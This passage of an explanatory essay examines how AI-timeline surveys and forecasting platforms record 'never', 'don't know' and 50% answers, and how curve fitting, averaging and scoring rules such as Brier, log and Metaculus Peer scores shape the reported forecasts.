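| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 19% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 19%. That median would be 47.5% if the first and third experts exchanged their figures in the middle column. The two methods agree exactly if ranking the experts by how confident they are that AGI will arrive gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. An approximate match is plausible, so 40% is a sensible estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

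Another complication is that the panelists forecast what the panel would say, which may differ from what is true. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raised this point about an earlier LEAP question. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid AI progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it was, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. She should then forecast that the panel will call it rapid with a probability of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The Forecasting Research Institute told titotal that it needs questions it can later score, and it is hard to score a question about whether progress was "really" rapid.

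The same calculation shows how far off the AGI figure might be. If an expert thinks the panel would recognise AGI 95% of the time and wrongly announce it 10% of the time, her 80% probability that the panel will agree implies a probability of about 82% for AGI itself. If she thinks the panel would recognise it only 85% of the time and wrongly announce it 5% of the time, the implied probability is about 94%. A panel more prone to false alarms would lower the figure. The panel might also take years to agree, in which case AGI would arrive before the date its members forecast.

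The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 and the chance that it arrives earlier but most panelists fail to recognise it, so it is not the experts' probability that AGI will never arrive.

### Dates beyond the end of the range

Metaculus faces a similar problem, because every date question on the platform covers a limited range. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasters draw a curve within that range, but the platform collects no curve beyond it. It records only the total probability past each end, and if the answer falls there, it scores that total as it would a yes-or-no forecast. (How to score a timeline while the milestone has still not arrived is a separate difficulty.)

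The probability beyond the upper end of a question's range combines "later" with "never", so its size depends on where the range stops. On the LEAP experts' curve, 60% of the probability would lie beyond a range ending in 2050, 40% beyond one ending in 2065, and 20% beyond one ending in 2100, even though the experts' opinion would be the same each time. Metaculus' *Question writing* advises authors to choose ranges that cover most possible outcomes, not just the most likely ones, which keeps the probability beyond the range small.

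The probability beyond a question's range is more informative about the chance of never when the range ends far in the future. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) runs until the end of 2199. In August 2025 the community's median was July 2032, and 1.4% of the probability lay beyond the range. The community therefore gave never a chance of at most 1.4%, and less if some of that probability was for arrival after 2199. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which uses a less demanding definition, had a median of May 2027 in July 2025, with 1.5% of the probability beyond its range.

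The August figures also show that forecasters can expect AGI later without becoming more doubtful that it will arrive at all. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for the same general AI question was April 2030, with 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199. By August, the median had moved more than two years later and the upper quartile had moved from 2038 to 2041, but the probability beyond 2199 had fallen slightly.

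It is hard to know how much thought forecasters gave to figures this small. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* describes an earlier version of the platform's interface in which forecasters could not enter the out-of-range percentage themselves. The software calculated it from the part of their curve that ran past the end of the range. Somebody like Nora, who thought a milestone would come within ten years or not at all, could not have expressed that with a single smooth hump. To put 80% beyond the range, she would have had to move the hump to the right or stretch it, which would have made her forecast look like Lena's or Wim's.

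## How surveys record "I don't know" and "never"

Surveys of AI forecasts mostly accept only numbers, but some respondents have opinions that are hard to enter as a number. Ines has no view on how likely a milestone is, but she may have to give a probability. Nora thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone never arrives, but she may have to give the year by which it is 90% likely to have arrived. Both have to enter something or leave a blank, and researchers then have to work out what they meant.

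### Answers of 50%

People who give probabilities in surveys say exactly 50% suspiciously often. According to Gouret's *What can we learn from the fifties?* (2015), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argue that some of them use the number to mean "fifty-fifty", a phrase that can mean "I really don't know". If so, the excess is partly a product of the questionnaire, and people would have less reason to write 50% if they could tick "don't know".

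In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) tested this explanation by asking 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. Respondents then said whether their number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. They were more likely to say they didn't know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another number. "Don't know" answers were also less closely related to respondents' age, diseases and visits to specialists, so these respondents seem to have been right that they didn't know.

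In 2008 the US Health and Retirement Study put a similar follow-up question to people who gave a 50% chance that shares would rise in value. They could say that a rise and a fall were about equally likely, or that they were unsure of the chances. The follow-up question separates Deepak, who has good evidence for 50%, from Carla, who has none. However, someone who answers 30% may be guessing too, and only people who answered 50% got the follow-up question.

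Gouret used a survey about the future value of a $1,000 investment to look for guesses among all the percentages people gave, not only 50%. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, then the chance that the investment would be worth more than various amounts. If someone says the lowest possible value is $600 but gives a 50% chance that the investment will be worth more than $500, the answers contradict each other so badly that the 50% can't express a real opinion. By this method, at least 65% of the 50% answers conveyed no information. But they made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers Gouret identified, so discarding every 50% answer would still leave many guesses.

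Readers of forecasts also fall back on 50%. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 people an intelligence forecast and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. Readers were more prone to answer 50% when the forecast used only words such as "likely" than when it gave a numerical range.

None of these studies concerned AI, and nobody seems to have repeated them with AI forecasters. The excess of 50% answers might be smaller among AI researchers, since Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that it was related to low education and low numeracy. But people who are good with numbers can still have no idea what AI will be able to do in forty years. A follow-up question would be an easy way to find out how many researchers mean "don't know" when they answer 50%.

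Surveys can also let people decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80% and others thought it was low, but a third group said too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. If the newspaper had required a number, the third group's answers would have looked like forecasts.

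### A box for "never"

Some older surveys of AI experts offered "never" as an answer. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked for the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". They could choose only one option, so we can't tell who was certain of "never" and who thought it slightly more likely than any other answer.

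In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) published these results along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked 170 people from four groups of experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents chose the years by which such machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For each probability, they could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

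The meaning of "never" depends on the probability in the question. Ticking it for 90% implies at least a 10% chance that the machines will never exist, while ticking it for 10% implies at least a 90% chance.

| Probability | Median year | Ticked "never" | Chance of never that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) | At least 90% |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) | At least 50% |
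| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) | At least 10% |

The 28 people in the last row were not all disbelievers. Some may have been 85% sure that the machines would eventually exist, and only seven put the chance at 50% or less. Someone who expected the machines after the year 5000 might also have ticked "never", though few can have done so. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so they were not supposed to count the chance that a catastrophe would stop it.

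Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median year for a 50% chance, but it matters more for a 90% chance. If all 170 people answered the 90% question, 142 gave a year, and half of those years were before 2075. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the 142 years, which could be well after 2075.

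Leaving these answers out also meant that a sceptic could raise the mean more by giving a very late year than by ticking "never". Changing one answer from 2075 to 5000 would raise the mean of 142 answers by about 21 years, whereas ticking "never" removed the person from the calculation.

Other answers suggest that some respondents held inconsistent views or misread a question. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to such machines, about 30 people (17.8%) selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance, so most of those 30 must have given a year or skipped that question.

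Some polls still offer a "never" option. In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 3.9% said that AGI cannot be achieved while 22.3% said that it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The 3.9% is far below the 41% at AI@50, but the respondents and definitions differ too much for us to measure a change of opinion.

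### Asking for dates or for probabilities

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times. It asks when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asks when they will be able to do the same for every *occupation*, which it calls full automation of labour.

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the respondents had not yet seen the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The combined forecast of 1,580 researchers gives a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

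The 2023 survey shows more clearly how the form of the question affects the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly split 2,778 researchers into two halves. One half gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within specified numbers of years. The raw answers below come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Each cell gives the median, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

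| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% (10 to 95%) | 10% (0 to 60%) |

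For all tasks, the median researcher put the 50% point 20 years away when asked for dates and 40 years away when asked for probabilities. The survey assigned researchers to the two formats at random, so a gap this large must come mainly from how the question was asked.

For all occupations, the medians among people who gave dates were 10% within 40 years and 50% within 70 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was 10% within 50 years. One person could believe both 10% within 50 years and 50% within 70 if she expected a lot to happen in between. But a straight line between the first group's two medians gives about 23% at 50 years, compared with the second group's 10%. If disbelief is a credence of 20% or less, the typical respondent is agnostic about the 50-year deadline when asked for dates and disbelieves in it when asked for probabilities.

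Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, and give both equal weight. The answers may differ because asking when a milestone will be 50% likely assumes that it eventually will be. Nora can easily give probabilities, but no year for 50% or 90%, because her probability never rises above 20%.

The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they were asked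 about all occupations, and this may have reminded them of difficulties.

Respondents may also have taken full automation of labour to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, although both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment.

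People who quote the survey usually give only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh also gave the date for occupations.

The form can affect very low probabilities even more. Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 study by the institute in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when they answered in per cent, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) doubts that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys write 5% when they mean something tiny, because 0% or 1% would be a more natural choice. That seems right,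 but she also suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a per cent. Someone who answers 0% may therefore be certain or may have rounded down.

### Who gives a number

Very few people in these surveys leave a question blank. According to Grace, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. The most skipped question, which 90% still answered, asked how many years it would be until machines could do the job of an AI researcher. Perhaps some who skipped it thought that machines never would, or had no idea when.

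AI Impacts also asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest option was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." Among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median chance given for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Grace uses this to show that people worried about AI are not responsible for the 5% figure, and it is good evidence for that. It also means that people much like Karl, who has never considered the question, can produce the same median as people who have studied it, so we can't tell from the median whether respondents had thought about the question before answering.

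### Dates hundreds of thousands of years away

Some of the answers behind the medians in the table are very strange. Among people who gave dates for automating all occupations, the *mean* time until this became 10% likely was 508,000 years. The mean was 784,000 years for 50% and just over a million years for 90%.

About 387 people answered this version of the question, so a mean of 784,000 years implies that their answers add up to roughly 300 million years. At least 85% of them answered 200 years or less, so nearly all of that total came from at most 58 people. A single answer of 300 million years would have been enough to produce this mean.

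Probably nobody has a serious forecast for AI 300 million years from now. Adamczewski describes respondents typing numbers into text fields, and the obvious explanation is that some people who thought "never" typed an enormous number. This is an inference from the means, and mistakes or jokes could have the same effect. AI Impacts has published the questionnaire and the individual answers, so researchers can check the inference against them.

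The answers about tasks also fit this explanation. Their mean was 41 years for a 10% chance, 1,310 years for 50% and 457,000 years for 90%. With about 857 respondents, a mean of 41 years rules out any answer above about 35,000 years. So nobody seems to have typed an enormous number to say that automating all tasks would never be even 10% likely, but at least one person did so for 90%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, "never" answers also became more common as the probability rose.

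### What fitting a curve removes

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Every such curve climbs towards 100% over time, so it leaves no probability for the milestone never arriving, even if the respondent thought it probably never would.

Suppose Nora answers 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 0.1 and a suitable scale seems to match well, giving 18.7%, 20% and 21.9%. In this range, the curve rises in proportion to time raised to the power 0.1, so for the probability to grow 2.5-fold, from 20% to 50%, the time must grow by a factor of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The curve therefore reaches 50% after about 190,000 years and keeps rising towards 100%, so it describes someone who is sure that the milestone will eventually arrive.

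Fitting a gamma curve can also remove a respondent's doubts about dates much closer to the present. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not three. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Her 10% chance that it would take longer or never happen shrank to 0.02%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, and in the worst ones the curve nearly matched two answers but was far from the answer for 10% or 90%.

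Adamczewski recommends curves that pass through all three answers. Such a curve preserves the respondent's 10% doubt that the milestone will arrive within 150 years, but if it spreads all its probability over dates, it still gives "never" no probability. We could match Nora's answers almost perfectly with a separate 80% probability of "never" and a gamma curve for the rest. But her answers stop at 50 years, so a curve on which the milestone arrives after hundreds of thousands of years can also match them almost perfectly. Researchers who want to know the probability of "never" therefore have to ask respondents for it.

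These errors matter mainly for what we conclude about individual respondents. Adamczewski tried several types of curve and found that the choice barely changed the combined forecast. A person who says "never" and one who says "in 10,000 years" both see almost no chance of the milestone arriving by 2047.

### Averages that look undecided

After fitting the curves, Grace and colleagues averaged them, taking the mean of everyone's probability for each year. A mean near 50% can come from people who are all undecided, or from people who firmly disagree. Compare two groups of 100 experts:

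| Group | Individual forecasts | Mean | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | All at 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Divided | Half at 2%, half at 98% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.23 |

For a forecast p, the quantity p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the forecaster is. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The uncertainty of the mean forecast, here 0.25 for both groups, equals the experts' average uncertainty plus the variance of their forecasts. In the divided group, about 92% of the 0.25 comes from disagreement. Nobody in that group is agnostic, even though their mean forecast is 50%.

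When Adamczewski plotted individual forecasts for automating all occupations, he found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near 0 and another near 1. The average curve passes between them and describes hardly anyone's opinion. He found no such strong division at any date in the forecasts for automating all tasks.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the split. Among people who gave probabilities, 85% put the chance of automating all occupations within 50 years, or by 2073, at 60% or less. Those who gave dates tended to expect automation sooner. The survey didn't ask the first group about any later year, so their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 come from the fitted curves. Adamczewski notes that one could describe expert opinion as undefined or unstable, rather than divided, because it depends so much on the question. Each researcher saw only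 one version, so we can't tell whether a particular researcher would have answered the other version differently.

The average curve for occupations also has a very long tail. In Adamczewski's reproduction, it reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but 80% only in 2843. This makes sense if a sizeable minority of experts have curves that stay near zero for centuries, since the average can't reach 80% until some of those curves rise. The 2843 date largely reflects the experts who expect automation extremely late or never, rather than a cautious forecast shared by the whole group.

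Taking the median instead doesn't solve the problem. If 51 experts say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%, but if two of the 51 switch to 98%, the median becomes 98%. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

He also considers the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a forecast p are p/(1 − p). This method is more sensitive than the ordinary mean to the difference between a low probability and a very low one. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, while 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%. The ordinary means are 5.5% and 5.05%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, or undefined if another forecast is 100%. At least half of those who gave probabilities for automating all occupations within ten years said 0%, so the method can't be used here without changing their answers.

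Adamczewski's most useful proposal is to show the spread of opinion along with the combined forecast. He merges the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a median of 20% for automation by 2048. A quarter of the individual forecasts for that year were below 1%, and another quarter were above 60%. The survey's published graphs showed a confidence interval for the average curve, along with a few dozen individual curves. That interval narrows as more people take part, even if they disagree just as much, so readers could easily mistake it for a consensus.

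### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to experts on its LEAP panel and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In 2025 the institute reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave to rapid and slow progress by 2030, though it had not asked for those chances.

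Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Similarly, if an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning may be much higher than 55%.

titotal also worked out how a panelist should predict a share of votes, rather than the single verdict in the earlier example. Suppose she again gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% to choose it otherwise. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 15%, or about 31%. This is her best answer if the institute grades answers by their squared error, as titotal says it does. If it graded them by the size of the error, without squaring, her best answer would be 15%, the share she thinks most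 likely. Neither answer is her 23%.

A panelist with no view about AI progress might answer 33% for each description because she expects the votes to divide evenly. A panelist who expects a unanimous vote, and thinks each of the three descriptions is equally likely to win it, would give the same answers.

Bouchard also complained that panelists could not choose "none of these", even though the slow scenario required substantial progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected almost no progress by 2030 had to count that outcome as "slow".

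Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covered outcomes below the slow scenario, and that panelists could understand this. He said that other survey questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. He agreed that the report should mention the "best matching" condition, but defended presenting the results as probabilities. He too wanted a question that the institute could score.

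The institute later corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, also of the institute, told titotal that the issue did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, since several pieces of evidence supported each one. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought this question was important because few others dealt with AI progress as a whole.

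The correction makes the wording accurate but doesn't show how panelists understood the question. At least one participating forecaster later said he had misread it, and others probably did too, since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. titotal suggests asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. The institute could score the second answer in 2030 and keep the first as a record of what each panelist believed.

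## Scoring a 50% forecast, a low forecast and an abstention

Suppose a forecasting platform posts the question "Will AI be able to do every fully remote job by the end of 2030?" Ines has no view, but she enters 50% because answers must be numbers. Tom believes it won't and enters 5%. Karl reads the question and abstains by leaving it blank. When the question resolves, the platform has two numbers and a blank to score, but no record of the forecasters' reasons.

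### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let f be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is (f − o)², the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, so it is ln f if the event happened and ln(1 − f) if it didn't. Log scores are never above zero. Dropping the minus sign turns them into losses, so that lower is better throughout this table:

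| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 2.996 | 0.051 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.605 | 0.010 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Only a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score, 0.25, whether or not the event happens, and every other forecast has a worse worst case. A 50% forecast also scores better than a number picked at random between 0 and 100%, which would average 0.33 whatever happened. This makes 50% a safe entry for Ines. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for AI systems' forecasts, describes 0.5 as the uninformed forecast. That description fits Ines but not Deepak, who said 50% after watching an AI system attempt 98 tasks, yet both get the same score.

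The two rules differ most at the extremes. If Tom goes from 5% to 1% and the event happens, his Brier score rises by 0.08, but his log loss rises by 1.6. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the log score is more sensitive to extreme errors. Metaculus prefers log scores for this reason, since one of its goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences. It accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which prevents infinite losses.

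Both rules are proper, which means a forecaster expects her best score from reporting her actual credence. Suppose a platform instead scored each forecaster by the probability she gave to what happened. Someone mildly doubtful, with a credence of 40%, would expect 0.52 from reporting it and 0.60 from reporting 0%, so she would enter 0% and look like a firm disbeliever. Ines has no credence to report, so she can't use properness to decide what to enter.

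### How often a 5% forecast can be wrong

Suppose Tom gives 5% to many events, and a share q of them happen. His average Brier score is 0.9025q + 0.0025(1 − q), or 0.0025 + 0.9q. Ines gives 50% to all of them and scores 0.25 whatever q is. They tie when 0.0025 + 0.9q = 0.25, or q = 27.5%. Under the log score, they tie when 2.996q + 0.051(1 − q) = 0.693, or q ≈ 21.8%. Under either rule, Ines scores better than Tom when q is above the tie point.

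| Low forecast | Break-even frequency, Brier | Break-even frequency, log |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 33.9% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 21.8% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 25.05% | 10.0% |

Under the Brier score, the break-even frequency is halfway between the low forecast and 50%, so it never falls below 25%, however low the forecast is. Under the log score, it keeps falling as the forecast gets lower, because the penalty for one event that someone called almost impossible can outweigh many correct forecasts.

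Tom can be badly miscalibrated and still score better than a constant 50% forecast. If 20% of his events happen, four times as many as he said, he beats the constant 50% under both rules. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that his probabilities were right. A forecaster whose 5% is accurate beats it about 99% of the time over just ten independent questions.

The break-even point also depends on who writes the questions, and so does whether 50% is a good default forecast. If a platform asks only about milestones that look just within reach, many of them will happen, but few will if it asks about far-fetched ones.

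### Metaculus and the blank

Metaculus grades forecasts in two ways, both based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. A forecaster who enters nothing gets 0 on both.

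Suppose ten people answer the question about remote jobs. Ines enters 50%, while Tom and eight others enter 5%.

| Forecaster | Baseline, event happens | Baseline, it doesn't | Peer, event happens | Peer, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (50%) | 0 | 0 | +230 | −64 |
| Tom (5%) | −332 | +93 | −26 | +7 |
| Karl (blank) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ines and Karl get the same Baseline score. Under the Peer score, Ines has in effect bet against nine people who think the event is very unlikely. She comes out ahead on average if such events happen more than 21.8% of the time, the same break-even frequency as before. That is an odd position for someone with no view, and if she wants to avoid taking sides, she should leave the question blank.

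A forecaster with a definite credence has no such reason to abstain. If she reports it, she can expect a Baseline score above 0 unless it is exactly 50%, and a Peer score above 0 unless everyone else gave the same number. These expectations depend on her own credence, which may be wrong, but they mean that abstaining makes sense mainly for people who can't settle on a number or don't want to spend time on the question.

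Metaculus tournaments give forecasters another reason to answer. A forecaster's tournament score is the sum of her Peer scores, with 0 for each question she skipped, and her share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum. Metaculus says the squaring encourages people to forecast every question and to do so early. One user complained that these incentives become messy for people who occasionally guess outside their own subject, and that they can't mark how confident they are in a forecast. Christian Williams of Metaculus replied that it was considering letting users exclude a forecast from their Peer score. That would let Ines enter her 50% without risking her Peer score on it.

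A forecaster can also abstain for part of the time a question is open. Metaculus averages scores over that whole time, counting 0 for any period before the first forecast. In its example, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. Her daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. That average combines a day of abstention, a day of mild doubt and three days of growing confidence, and nobody could separate them using the average alone.

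A forecaster can get a high score without having an opinion. Metaculus concedes that someone who always copied the community forecast would get a high Baseline score. To discourage this, it hides the community forecast for the first part of many tournament questions.

### ForecastBench and the choice of questions

According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench scores, an AI system must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark fills in the rest with 50% forecasts. ForecastBench therefore treats an abstention the same as a blank caused by a software fault.

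The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) point out that the index isn't a percentage of correct answers. Someone who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51.

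Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper but later withdrew the claim. With a single question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the distance between forecast and outcome, so a person with a credence of 40% would again do best by entering 0%. Over the roughly 500 questions in a ForecastBench round, luck has little effect on the average Brier score, so the incentive to exaggerate should be tiny.

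The people who run such a benchmark also have to stop forecasters from looking good by picking easy questions. Suppose there are 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each event in the easy questions has a 5% chance of happening, and each event in the hard ones has a 30% chance. Olga answers all the questions and always gives the true chance. Pavel answers only the easy ones and says 15% each time.

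| Expected Brier score | Olga | Pavel |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Hard questions | 0.210 | none |
| Average over questions answered | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Average with blanks filled at 50% | 0.129 | 0.154 |
| Average adjusted for difficulty | 0.129 | 0.139 |

Pavel forecasts worse than Olga on every question he answers, yet his raw average is less than half of hers. Filling his blanks at 50% puts him behind her, but it penalizes him very unevenly for skipping questions. A blank scores only 0.04 worse than Olga's forecast on a hard question but would score 0.20 worse on an easy one.

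The last row uses a difficulty adjustment. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes ForecastBench's version, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty of a reference set. ForecastBench used the result as its official measure until March 2026 and has since converted it to the Brier Index. In the example, I used Olga's expected score as each question's difficulty because no forecast has a better expected score than the true chance. In practice, nobody knows the true chance. For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench uses the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, so a system that copies that price gets the same adjusted score on every question.

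The comparison between people and machines depends heavily on the adjustment, because superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this objection, and although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, it is right that the comparison is not head to head. Metaculus has had a similar problem with its contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. Its *Q4 AI Benchmarking* describes 122 questions for both groups and another 280 for bots only. The shared questions were a little harder and more uncertain, and a 50% forecast loses less relative to other forecasts on such questions.

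### Four surprises in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned what AI systems could do, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

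| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

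If we score these figures as yes-or-no forecasts of events that happened, the superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The average log losses, in the same order, are 2.60, 1.55 and 0.69. On the Baseline scale, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the olympiad would have scored −444, while a 50% forecast or no forecast would have scored 0.

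If the four results support anyone, they support the people who confidently expected rapid progress, far more than those who said they had no idea. Someone who forecast 95% each time would have had a Brier score of 0.0025.

Comparing a 50% forecast with these figures is also somewhat artificial. The benchmark questions asked for scores on a scale, and the olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so the "outcome" in each row is presumably a score at least as high as the one reached, or a gold medal at least as early as 2025. An event defined from the result in this way has always happened, and nobody in 2022 could have entered 50% for it, because nobody knew what the threshold would be. The figures do show that progress on all four questions was faster than both groups expected. Good forecasters should find that results fall on the fast side of their expectations about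 half the time, and far into the fast tail only occasionally.

How surprising this is depends on how the four results are related. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence against them. But all four came from the same development, the rapid improvement of language models. If the results were as closely linked as the probabilities allow, the probability of all four would have been that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the two figures are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The true figure is somewhere between these extremes. I think it is much nearer the second, so the four results together may be little more surprising than the least likely one alone.

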